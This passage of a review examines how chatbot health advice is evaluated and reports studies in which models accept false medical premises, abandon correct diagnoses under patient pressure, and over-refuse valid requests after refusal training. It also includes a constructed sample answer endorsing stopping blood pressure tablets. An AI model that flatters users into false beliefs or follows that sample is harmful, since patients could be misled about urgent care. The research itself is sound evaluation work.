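Agreement between raters can also be low when the answers are all of similar quality. In *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions*, four raters scored answers about knee pain from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek. Their agreement, measured by an intraclass correlation for which 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for GPT-5's answers but −0.30 for Grok 4's. A negative value means the raters disagreed about each answer more than the answers differed from one another. The four chatbots' median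 scores were all between 53.5 and 55.25. The paper reports that GPT-5 scored significantly lower than the other three, but a gap of less than two points means little when raters disagree this much.

The same chatbot answers can score very differently on two kinds of rating. *Evaluation of ChatGPT-4 as an Online Outpatient Assistant in Puerperal Mastitis Management* (Dolu, Ay and colleagues, 2025) tested an older model, GPT-4o mini, on 15 questions in Turkish about breast infections in nursing mothers. The five authors, all surgeons or surgical trainees, rated each answer for length, clarity, accuracy, agreement with guidelines and safety. The average was 22.7 out of 25, which the study classed as "excellent". The same answers averaged 27.4 out of 75 on DISCERN, on the border between "very poor" and "poor", and scored zero on all the JAMA benchmarks.

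Both results could be right, because the surgeons judged whether the answers were correct and safe. DISCERN gives higher scores to answers that describe treatment options, and only 2 of the 15 questions were about treatment. But the surgeons' ratings were not very reliable, since one surgeon gave every answer full marks for accuracy and another gave an average of 3.9 out of 5.

Many researchers don't use an established instrument. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang and Ko, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged chatbots' health answers. Only two relied solely on a validated instrument such as DISCERN. Most used simple rating scales or criteria that the researchers wrote for that study. Terms also varied in meaning. "Usefulness", for example, meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others.

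In 51 of the 71 studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty, and at least 22 studies had only one or two raters. Some of these clinicians rated how understandable or empathetic an answer would seem to a patient, which patients could have judged better. Only 12 studies assessed whether an answer could cause harm. Only one listed sensitivity to the wording of the question among its limitations, although wording is one of the things that varies most between real users. Yang and Ko recommend that researchers define each point on a scale, illustrate it with sample answers and let raters practise before they start.

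### One question, asked once

Almost all the studies in Whittaker and Sun's synthesis asked the chatbot each question only once, although a single answer may not be typical. The ChatGPT-5.4 study is an exception, as it generated five answers to each of its three questions. All the scores fell between 38.5 and 48, which is fairly stable. But the study did not check the facts, and answers with similar scores can give different advice.

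None of the 42 studies included follow-up questions, so the raters did not see how chatbots respond when a patient writes back because they don't understand an answer or don't like it.

If researchers ask all their questions in one chat, the earlier questions and answers can affect the later answers. *Evaluation of the quality of information provided by ChatGPT* used a single session in May 2024 to ask 25 questions about surgery for a torn biceps tendon, so the last question came after 24 others and their answers. Barsal Çetiner and Singin started a new chat each time, which makes it a different test even with the same questions. Of the 42 studies in the synthesis, 31 (74%) did not describe their procedure.

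Whittaker and Sun looked at whether this chat history affected scores. They reasoned that researchers who described no procedure had probably kept the chat going, while those in the other 11 studies seemed to have cleared the history. In the 44 tests with no stated procedure, DISCERN scores rose with the number of questions, and the number of questions accounted for 39% of the variation in scores. In the 42 tests where researchers had probably cleared the history, scores fell as the number of questions rose.

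Other things being equal, their model for all the tests together lowers a study's predicted score by 53 divided by the number of questions. A study with 5 questions loses 10.6 points and one with 20 loses about 2.7, so the study with 20 questions is predicted to score about 8 points higher. That gap is larger than the difference between the older and newer chatbots, although its margin of error is wide (roughly 2 to 14 points).

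Context is a plausible explanation. Earlier questions about a torn tendon, for instance, make a chatbot more likely to answer a question about "recovery" with details about tendon surgery. If so, each published score partly reflects the earlier questions, and a patient who asks only the seventeenth question on the list should expect a worse answer than the one the raters saw.

But the evidence for this is weak. Whittaker and Sun assumed that researchers had kept the history unless they reported clearing it, and some may have cleared it without saying so. They also point out that a longer list may include more questions that chatbots answer well. The bigger problem is that scores fell with longer lists when the history was cleared, even though the length should have made no difference without earlier questions in the conversation. Either something else about these studies affected the scores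 or the fall was due to chance, and either could also explain the rise in the other group. The 42 tests also came from only 11 studies, and chatbots in the same study usually got the same questions, so there were only about 11 list lengths to compare.

To test this directly, researchers could simply ask the same chatbot the same list of questions in one long chat and in separate chats, then have raters score the answers without knowing which type of chat each came from.

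Even a real effect would apply only to conversations like those in these studies, where the history consisted of neutral questions chosen by researchers and the chatbot's own replies. It included nothing like the messages of someone who has decided that their blood pressure tablets are making them ill and argues the point for five turns. Whittaker and Sun expect more natural conversations to improve the answers because patients would add detail, which is reasonable if the detail is relevant and true.

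Whittaker and Sun graded the certainty of this evidence with GRADE, a system that medical reviewers use to rate how much they can trust a body of research. It has four levels, and observational studies start at "low", the second from the bottom. Whittaker and Sun moved every study down to "very low", citing the untrained raters, the missing procedures and the wide disagreement over scores.

### The CHART reporting guideline

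Fewer than 40% of the 137 early studies reported basic facts such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions. This poor reporting led Huo and colleagues to develop the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), a checklist for reporting studies of chatbot health advice. In two survey rounds, 531 people, including clinicians, AI researchers, journal editors and patients, rated possible items. A panel of 48 then agreed on 12 items with 39 subitems.

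Authors following CHART should name the model and its version, print their prompts and explain how they wrote them. They should give the date and place of the queries, state whether each prompt went into a separate chat, and supply every answer they received. They should define the standard they used to judge the answers, describe the raters, and say whether the raters knew which chatbot wrote each answer. Other items cover reproducibility and harmful or misleading answers.

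If authors comply, several of the problems above become manageable. Whittaker and Sun would not have had to guess which researchers had cleared the chat history. Other teams could rescore the published answers with trained raters or a different instrument. One completed form, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, records 450 chat sessions with five named chatbots between June 12 and 18, 2025, and lists the follow-up prompts separately. Readers can see from these details that the test was more demanding than asking a list of questions once.

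Disclosure does not improve the study itself, however. A team can report truthfully that two of its own members scored the answers without training. The checklist has no item on whether the chatbot could draw on notes from earlier conversations. Authors fill it in mainly with page numbers, as in one study's *CHART Checklist*, where the entry for patient involvement in the evaluation is "N/A". Huo and colleagues describe CHART as a guide to reporting, not a tool for judging quality, and note that no such tool exists yet for studies of this kind.

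CHART also does not require researchers to use questions like those patients ask. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* follows CHART and includes the completed checklist. Its authors put 20 questions to five chatbots and analysed the 100 answers. They derived all the questions from clinical guidelines, gave each a single purpose, and accurately describe them as "non-patient prompts".

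## What do chatbots do with a false or incomplete premise?

Many of the scoring studies used questions that contained few mistakes. Other researchers deliberately put a mistake into the question, or collect real questions that already contain one, and count how often the chatbot accepts it. Some of these tests are single-turn, with one question and one answer, like version B of the blood pressure example. Others are multi-turn, like version C, where the user keeps arguing.

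### A false premise in the question

Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, so an honest reply to someone who asks why one is safer than the other must correct the premise. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on requests of this kind, built from 50 pairs of brand and generic names. The models could match such names almost perfectly when asked directly, so ignorance could not explain a wrong answer. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B did best, refusing 21.

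Changing the prompt made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues told the models they could refuse and prompted them to recall the facts about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o turned down 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. A user who believes the premise has no reason to add such hints. A company could put the permission to refuse in its standing instructions, but it could not list in advance the facts needed for every mistaken question.

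These requests are artificial, and real patients usually bury a mistaken belief in a longer story. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) draws such stories from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer the public's questions. GPT-5 went through 33,090 exchanges from 2013 to 2022 and summarised both the question the patient asked and the question the clinician in effect answered. If the two differed substantially, the model listed the assumptions the clinician had rejected. This process selected 1,103 exchanges, or one in thirty. A physician checked samples and found that 7 of 300 selected exchanges did not belong and that 1 of 60 excluded exchanges should have been selected.

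In one example, which the researchers wrote to resemble the real posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe. The toe is red, and she asks how best to remove what she thinks is a splinter. Because she has diabetes, she needs someone to examine the toe at once, so how to remove a splinter is the wrong question. GPT-5's response included a warning that infections can develop quickly and that she should not try to remove the splinter if the toe was red, followed by steps for dealing with the splinter.

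Sambara and colleagues asked five models 100 of the real questions. They recorded whether each answer corrected at least one false assumption and whether it still gave the information requested.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Still answered as asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |

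At least 61 of GPT-5's 100 answers must have done both. Physicians also read ten GPT-5 answers that contained a correction, and in three the correction took up at most 5% of the text.

The second column is a strict measure. An answer that sends the woman to an emergency department but also describes how to remove a splinter counts as a failure, although she might well follow the first piece of advice. The study did not test what readers do with such answers. It also can't show that the models do worse than a typical doctor, because the researchers selected exchanges in which a clinician had already rejected the premise.

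Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. This might give a model a chance to notice a bad premise. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested this idea in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, using about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims. Each claim appeared in five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim is right. In December 2025, they gave these requests to six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with reasoning on and with it off or kept to a minimum.

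Reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims, and between 37% and 70% when the wording was most insistent. The models also gave fewer neutral answers when they reasoned, so their mistakes sounded more confident. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which two of the models supported false claims. In 43% of them, the reasoning picked out supporting facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence, and about 12% included invented evidence.

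These figures are at best a rough guide to health advice, since only 1,945 of the claims concern health. In the two strongest wordings, the user also asks for a piece of writing. Someone who demands an article defending a claim may want material for a debate, and a model that supplies it has made a different kind of mistake from one that misleads a patient.

### When the user argues back

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested how the timing of a user's false claim affects a model's answers. They took 500 questions with published answers from US National Institutes of Health websites and had a model write a plausible false claim for each, which a physician checked. In half the trials, the user stated the claim at the start. In the rest, the user asked the question alone and then used the claim to challenge the model's answer. The researchers also varied the user's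 claimed profession, any invented sources the user cited, and whether the model's instructions contained the correct answer. With five models and ten repetitions, they ran 1.2 million trials.

The models agreed with the false claim in 2.53% of trials when the question included it, and in 6.99% when it was used to challenge a correct answer. The order may matter less than these figures suggest, because the second covers only conversations in which the model first answered correctly. Ping and colleagues also note that SycEval, an earlier study with questions from the same collection, found more sycophancy when the claim came first.

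The other variables had some odd effects. In follow-up challenges, models gave in to 9.01% of users who said they were physicians and 5.05% of those who presented themselves as laypeople. When a false claim came with the question, models accepted it more often if it cited several invented sources (3.08%) than if it cited none (1.99%). When the claim came afterwards, they accepted it less often with invented sources (5.67%) than without (8.69%). Even with the correct answer in their instructions, the models gave in to 6.30% of follow-up challenges, compared with 7.80% without it.

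The type of question mattered more than the choice of model. Models gave in 16.6% of the time on questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk, and between 1.8% and 5.5% on other subjects. A researcher could therefore make the same model look safe or unsafe by choosing different questions. Rates also varied widely between models in follow-up challenges, from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B also graded all the answers, including its own, although its grades agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample.

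A patient with a wrong belief may raise it more than once. *The Patient Is Always Right* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia whose son later told the story to The New York Times. In 2025, an AI's answers led Riley to believe that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. Two doctors whose study the AI had cited told the family that this was wrong. Riley refused treatment until it was too late to help, and died.

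Their experiment, from October 2026, used 1,391 written cases with known diagnoses. Each of nine models read a case in the patient's own words and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. A second model, playing the patient, then insisted on a belief for three turns without adding any symptoms. The belief could be a wrong diagnosis close to the right one, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ, or a disease that does not exist, such as "Avernex syndrome". The medical facts stayed the same, so only the patient's insistence gave the model a reason to change its list.

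The models moved the patient's wrong diagnosis to the top of the list in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was close to the correct one. These averages include some small, old models. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions of two popular chatbots at the time, adopted the close but wrong diagnosis in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, respectively. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, while Luna did in 2.8% of conversations and Gemma 3 27B in half.

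Models also often switched from their own diagnosis to a third one that nobody had proposed. Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close but wrong belief, far more often than it accepted the belief. When a simulated patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis 65.0% of the time. On the exam-style cases, where models usually start out right, accuracy fell by 11 to 32 percentage points for every model under pressure from a close but wrong belief. The two commercial models lost about 12 points each.

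Some of these changes were reasonable or meaningless. The other cases were hard. OpenAI's o3 model had correctly diagnosed only about half of them in earlier work, so many of the abandoned diagnoses were probably wrong to begin with. Luna's list may also be somewhat unstable, because Luna was one of two models that made fewer changes after some other follow-up than after a neutral question.

The most persuasive simulated patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed for years. Models adopted this patient's belief in 43.0% of conversations, compared with 12.6% to 21.9% for the three other characters who named a diagnosis. Manoranjan and colleagues based the character on research about real patients, who often do wait years for a rare disease diagnosis. A model that learned to reject this story every time would fail the patients for whom it is true.

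### A friend who says it is nothing

Sometimes the premise is somebody else's opinion. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested OpenAI's health product in January 2026, two days after its launch (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 short cases in 16 versions each and asked it how urgently the person needed care, on a four-point scale from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department now. Half the versions included a comment from a friend or relative, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious".

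In the 30 cases for which the doctors on the team accepted either of two neighbouring levels, the advice shifted in 8 of 240 answers without a comment (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). The paper's summary attributes this difference to friends and family playing symptoms down, but the comments also included false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts with a comment, 30 stayed within the range the doctors had accepted.

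A friend's comment can change ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases, but the test did not find this effect in clear-cut cases that needed prompt care. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the advice in these cases was not urgent enough in 17.9% of answers without a comment and 13.4% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

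The study received more attention for finding that ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice in 52% of emergency answers, a result that has little to do with premises. That figure comes from four cases about two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Pulse Today, a British publication for GPs, carried OpenAI's reply that the study did not reflect typical use and that the company continually updates the model.

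*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same cases, mostly without the friend's comment. On the four emergency cases, 17% of answers were not urgent enough in the original format, which required the models to choose a letter from A to D. The figure was 50% when the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they asked for a single letter in reply to the reworded message. None of the free answers was more than one level too low on the scale.

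In a smaller check that did include the comment, GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency department in all 16 versions of an asthma case and all 16 of a diabetes case. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of the asthma versions and 9 of the diabetes versions, and the comment made the lower level of urgency more likely. This kind of premise can therefore still affect the advice of some newer models.

### What people leave out

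To study an incomplete premise, researchers have to know what the person could have said. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led study, gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios and recorded what they typed. Participants imagined having one of ten medical problems at home. The study randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly web search and their own knowledge. Participants then chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

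When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People who used them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases and were no better at it than the control group.

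Part of the loss occurred because people left out information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model had asked.

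The rest of the loss came when the model named a relevant condition but participants left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. A chatbot that collected every missing fact would still face this problem.

Small differences in a message could also change the advice greatly. When two people described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Several people mainly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which leave out most of the details and suggest an explanation. One person seems to have withheld information to test the model's suggestions.

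The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might say more, or be too frightened to speak clearly. But these participants are probably a better guide than simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues replaced the people with a language model, the chatbots scored higher, and the results only weakly matched those from the human conversations. The exact percentages from Manoranjan and colleagues may be unreliable for the same reason, since their patient was also a model.

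A sensible reply to an incomplete message asks for the missing fact or makes the advice depend on it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues searched 720 free answers from their six models for signs of either approach. In 60% of them, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. In 37%, the model asked at least one question, with rates from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. The counts come from keyword searches and are approximate.

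This is encouraging, but the test was single-turn, so the researchers could not see what happened after the patient checked their blood sugar or failed to. People in the Oxford study could continue the conversation and still ended up with poor answers, but they were using older models.

### Why models go along with the user

One proposed cause is training on human approval. After a model has learned to continue text, its developer collects people's judgements of which of two answers is better, trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgements, and adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. Manoranjan and colleagues cite several studies by other teams that found preference models reward agreement, and one that found models trained to be warmer more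 often validate false beliefs.

A GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had this problem. The company later said that giving users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a larger role in training had weakened other signals that kept the problem in check. Its routine tests had not caught the change. The episode supports the approval explanation, because the model's behaviour changed visibly just after a known change in training, but OpenAI had changed other things in the same update. None of the health experiments described here compared the model before and after the update.

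Another explanation comes from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Listeners normally accept the background assumptions in a question, because checking every one would stall the conversation. If someone asks which antibiotic clears a cold fastest, the expected reply is the name of an antibiotic. A model trained on human conversation and rewarded for being helpful may learn to reply the same way. Sambara and colleagues argue that training encourages models to treat helpfulness as answering the question asked, whereas a good doctor often declines to answer it.

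In another experiment that supports this, they gave each model a list of the false assumptions in the question, taken from the clinician's reply, so that it no longer had to find them. The models then corrected at least one assumption in 92% to 100% of answers. But GPT-5 still answered the question as asked in 60% of cases, down from 73%, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 33%, down from 60%. Missing knowledge therefore explains only part of the problem, because a model can correct a false premise and still give the advice that depends on it.

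A chatbot's tendency to please users is difficult to separate from its tendency to answer the question as asked, since people may give better ratings to answers that do what they asked. A developer would have to address the two differently, though. Giving less weight to users' ratings might reduce flattery, but a model could still describe how to remove the splinter because the question was about splinters.

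The third explanation is pressure over repeated turns, since the user's belief takes up more of the conversation as an argument goes on. But Manoranjan and colleagues found that most changes of diagnosis happened after the first objection, so a single "I don't think that's right" may account for most of the effect.

Ping and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two models to find out why they give in to follow-up challenges. The models gave in to less than 2% of challenges when they devoted little of their reasoning to their own earlier answer, and to about 77% when they devoted more than 40% to it. This does not show that revisiting an answer causes a model to give in, because a model already moving towards the user's claim might also revisit its answer more. The researchers also point out that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its output.

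The models' reasoning may also explain the odd effect of invented sources. Models devoted 24.1% of their reasoning to the user's claim and evidence when fake sources came in a follow-up, and 18.2% when they came with the question. A model that has already answered may be able to spend more of its reasoning on a suspicious citation.

### The case for following the user

Advice that ignored what users say would be much worse. In the ChatGPT Health test, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested each case with and without measurements such as test results. Accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9% when the measurements were included. For people who could safely stay at home, the share of answers that unnecessarily told them to see a doctor fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. The model could not check the measurements, so it was relying on the user's word, as it would with a false premise.

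Training models to refuse illogical requests can also make them refuse valid ones. Chen and colleagues trained two of their models further on 300 examples of illogical requests with clear refusals. GPT-4o mini then refused all 100 new illogical requests about cancer drugs, compared with 12 before the training. But it complied with only 15 of 20 valid requests, and Llama 3 8B with only 12 of 20. The researchers considered this a reasonable balance because the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests is a small sample, but a health product that refused a quarter of valid questions would frustrate many people, including some who needed the answer.

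The reasoning study found a similar trade-off in one small model. With reasoning switched on, Qwen 3 8B handled false claims better (67.2% accuracy, up from 54.7%) but true claims worse (69.8%, down from 76.8%). Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, so the trade-off is avoidable. Sambara and colleagues did not measure how often models correct people who are right, but they acknowledge that doctors make mistakes too and that doubting what patients report can damage patients' trust.

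Most of these experiments tested older models, which limits what they can show about chatbots today. Chen and colleagues and the Oxford team tested models from 2024 or earlier. The MedRedFlag, presupposition and *Why LLMs Give In* papers appeared in 2026 but used models from 2025 or earlier. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health when it was new, but it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model. Only Fraile Navarro and colleagues and Manoranjan and colleagues included models released in 2026.

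Newer models probably resist false premises better, but the headline figures exaggerate the progress. The 100% in the Tylenol test came from a single request for a false explanation, while Claude Sonnet 5's 10.7% came from a three-turn argument about a diagnosis. Comparisons within one experiment are fairer. When Manoranjan and colleagues had the patient insist on a close but wrong diagnosis, Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, changed its leading diagnosis in 80.2% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29.5%. Size accounts for some of that gap, since the larger Llama 3.3 70B changed its diagnosis in 65.2%. Medical training can also help. MedGemma 27B changed its diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations, compared with 79.2% for Gemma 3 27B, the general model Google based it on.

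## Can a quality rating detect an answer built on a false premise?

A rater can assess a leaflet by reading it alone, but a chatbot's answer may be based on a mistake in the user's message. A rater who sees only the answer may then find nothing wrong. Whether a rating can detect such a mistake therefore depends on the questions it includes and on how much of the conversation the rater sees.

### Scoring an answer with DISCERN

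In version B of the blood pressure example, the person says that the tablets are making them dizzy and that they are stopping the tablets, then asks which supplements to take instead. The answer below accepts all of this. It is an invented example of bad advice, not a real chatbot's output.

> This guide to supplements is for someone coming off blood pressure tablets because of dizziness. It does not cover prescription medicines. Magnesium helps blood vessels relax. It lowers blood pressure slightly in some trials and can cause diarrhoea. Beetroot juice contains nitrate, which the body turns into a gas that widens the vessels. It may lower your reading by a few points and can upset the stomach. The trials were small, and nobody can say in advance which will suit you. Untreated high blood pressure can lead to a stroke, so it is best to start soon. Neither supplement should interfere with work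 or driving. Less salt and more exercise also help. You could talk to your family about which changes would be easiest to keep up, and take a list of what you are using to your next appointment.

Suppose the answer also links each claim to a full, dated reference and ends with the address of a heart charity. Most of its sentences are defensible on their own. The danger lies in what it takes for granted, namely that the tablets are the cause, that the decision to stop is settled, and that a supplement can do the tablets' job. A more cautious answer, also constructed, might read:

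> Please don't stop the tablets yet. They are a common cause of dizziness, but there are others, and stopping suddenly can send your blood pressure up. Ring your doctor or pharmacist today and tell them whether the dizziness comes on when you stand. They may lower the dose or change the tablet. No supplement is a safe replacement. If you faint or have chest pain, call an ambulance.

These are plausible scores for the two answers under the rules in Charnock's handbook:

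| DISCERN question | Agreeable answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear aims | 5 | 1 |
| 2. Achieves its aims | 5 | not rated |
| 3. Relevant | 5 | 5 |
| 4. Clear sources | 5 | 1 |
| 5. Clear dates | 5 | 1 |
| 6. Balanced | 4 | 3 |
| 7. Further support | 5 | 1 |
| 8. Uncertainty | 5 | 3 |
| 9. How treatment works | 5 | 1 |
| 10. Benefits | 5 | 1 |
| 11. Risks | 5 | 5 |
| 12. What happens without treatment | 5 | 5 |
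| 13. Quality of life | 4 | 1 |
| 14. Other choices exist | 5 | 5 |
| 15. Shared decisions | 4 | 5 |
| 16. Overall | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 77 | 41 |

On the usual bands, the agreeable answer is "excellent" and the cautious answer is "fair". Some of that gap is due to length, since adding an introduction, some references and an explanation of how the tablets work would raise the cautious answer's score. The totals show that an answer can give dangerous advice and still get almost every point, though not that DISCERN favours such advice.

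The answer earns several of its points through the way it accepts the premise. It says at the start that it covers supplements and not prescription medicines. The handbook allows a text to cover a single treatment if it makes this clear and acknowledges that other choices may exist, so the answer loses no points for its narrow scope. Questions 9 to 11 apply only to the treatments a text describes, so it also loses none for failing to mention what the tablets do for the person. It even earns a 5 on question 12 for its warning about strokes, although the warning serves to hurry the person into taking supplements.

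Question 3, on relevance, comes closest to penalising the premise. One DISCERN hint is to consider whether recommendations are "realistic or appropriate", and according to the handbook, a text should not contain assumptions the reader finds inappropriate. Charnock's examples include a diabetes booklet written as if all young people live with their families, and a factsheet on surgery written as if every reader is a married housewife. Readers can see that these assumptions by the writer are wrong. But the assumption in version B is the reader's own, so they have no reason to object to it and would probably give the answer a 5.

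A pharmacist would recognize the false premise. Suppose they give the agreeable answer 1 for relevance, 2 for balance, 3 for other choices, 2 for shared decisions and 1 overall. The total falls to 63, which is still just high enough to be rated "excellent". The overall score of 1 would also go against Charnock's guideline, because 11 of the other 15 ratings are 4 or higher.

Real chatbots often give fewer references than this. If the agreeable answer gave no sources or dates and mentioned no charity, it would score 1 on each of those questions and perhaps 3 for balance, for a total of 64.

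No published study appears to have used DISCERN to score answers that accept a false premise. The experiments on false premises mostly counted corrections or wrong answers, while the DISCERN studies mostly used neutral questions. A study could easily combine the two approaches by having trained raters use DISCERN to score answers that accept a false premise and answers that correct it, matched for length and references.

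### Instruments made for AI answers

Researchers have built several instruments for chatbots, and most include a question about accuracy, which DISCERN lacks. *Pilot Testing of a Tool to Standardize the Assessment of the Quality* (Sallam, Barakat and Sallam, 2023) presents CLEAR, which has five items. The rater scores each from 1 to 5, judging whether the content is sufficient, accurate, evidence-based, clear and free of irrelevant information. Totals run from 5 to 25, and 19 or more counts as "very good", a cut-off that the developers call arbitrary.

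Two specialists checked the wording, and then 32 health professionals whom the developers knew rated eight short statements, some deliberately false. The statement that large daily amounts of cinnamon cure high blood pressure averaged 6.8 points out of 25. CLEAR can therefore detect a false claim about a remedy when the claim is in the text and the rater knows it is false.

The pilot also suggests that the five items are not really separate. The statement that cigarettes are completely harmless is clear and stays on its subject, but it averaged 1.4 for clarity and 1.3 for relevance. The raters seem to have marked it down on everything because it was false. This would also help explain the high values of Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the scores on different items move together and ranged from 0.67 to 0.98.

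Sallam and colleagues then used the final version of CLEAR to score four chatbots' answers to five questions. One question, which asked why there is a tracking microchip in the covid vaccine, came closest to testing a false premise. The four answers scored from 19 to 25, and all got full marks for accuracy, so the chatbots presumably rejected the claim. The result therefore doesn't show how an answer that accepts a false premise would score on CLEAR. The microchip claim is also well known, and a plausible mistake about one's own tablets would be harder for both the chatbot and the rater to spot.

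Raters using QAMAI score an answer from 1 to 5 on each of accuracy, clarity, relevance, completeness, sources and usefulness. Vaira, Lechien and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of the Quality Analysis of Medical Artificial Intelligence (QAMAI) tool*, adapted it from the modified DISCERN. They had 27 head and neck surgeons score 30 answers that GPT-4 wrote in May 2023, then score them again ten days later. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.88, and agreement between surgeons was 0.983, where 1 is perfect.

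That second figure appears, from the statistics reported with it, to describe the reliability of the average across all the surgeons. Averages of many raters are much steadier than a single rater's scores, and the standard conversion gives about 0.7 for one surgeon. With only two or three raters, reliability should fall between 0.7 and the reported figure.

The relevance item is a bigger problem for false premises because it rates whether the information directly answers the question. The agreeable answer does, while the cautious answer names no supplements and might lose a point or two. A surgeon could mark the agreeable answer down for accuracy, but only by treating the unspoken assumption as part of what the answer claims, and QAMAI has no instruction to do so. The validation wouldn't have exposed the problem, because Vaira and colleagues had removed errors from the questions and told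 GPT-4 to act as a head and neck surgeon, be exhaustive and cite its sources. Few patients write like that. Later studies still cite QAMAI as validated, including *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, which uses it for answers about bruised lungs.

*Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT as a Patient Education Tool* (Gibson, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) used DISCERN-AI, a shortened version of DISCERN, to rate eight answers about prostate cancer. DISCERN-AI keeps questions 3 to 9, each scored from 1 to 3. It drops the questions on benefits, risks, what happens without treatment and shared decisions, which are the most likely to make a rater think about the missing tablets. The published score bands run from 6 to 18, which would fit six questions, but seven questions scored this way give totals from 7 to 21.

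Seven urologists reviewed the same answers separately, and their comments show that a score can differ greatly from an expert's opinion. The answer about screening scored highest of the eight on DISCERN-AI and was the only one rated "excellent". One urologist wrote that it "gives a very one-sided view of prostate cancer screening", although DISCERN-AI is supposed to measure balance. In an earlier trial on breast and bowel cancer questions, the instrument's items were consistent with each other (alpha = 0.85), but consistent items can still be wrong. Gibson and colleagues say that the instrument's validity needs further testing and that they did not study longer conversations.

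### HealthBench and criteria for each conversation

OpenAI's HealthBench uses separate criteria for each conversation. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria covering accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and instruction following. A language model generated most of the 5,000 conversations from situations that physicians had listed.

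Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a good answer should avoid. The tested model reads the conversation and replies to the last message. Another model then decides, yes or no, whether the reply meets each criterion. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the remaining steps: the scorer works out a score for each conversation, averages these scores and sets any average below zero to zero. The score for one conversation is

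score = points for all criteria the reply meets ÷ total positive points available

For version B, a physician might write these five criteria (again invented):

- tells the person not to stop before speaking to a doctor or pharmacist (+10)
- asks which tablets they take, or for a recent reading (+5)
- explains that the dizziness may have another cause (+5)
- uses plain language (+5)
- offers supplements as a replacement (−10)

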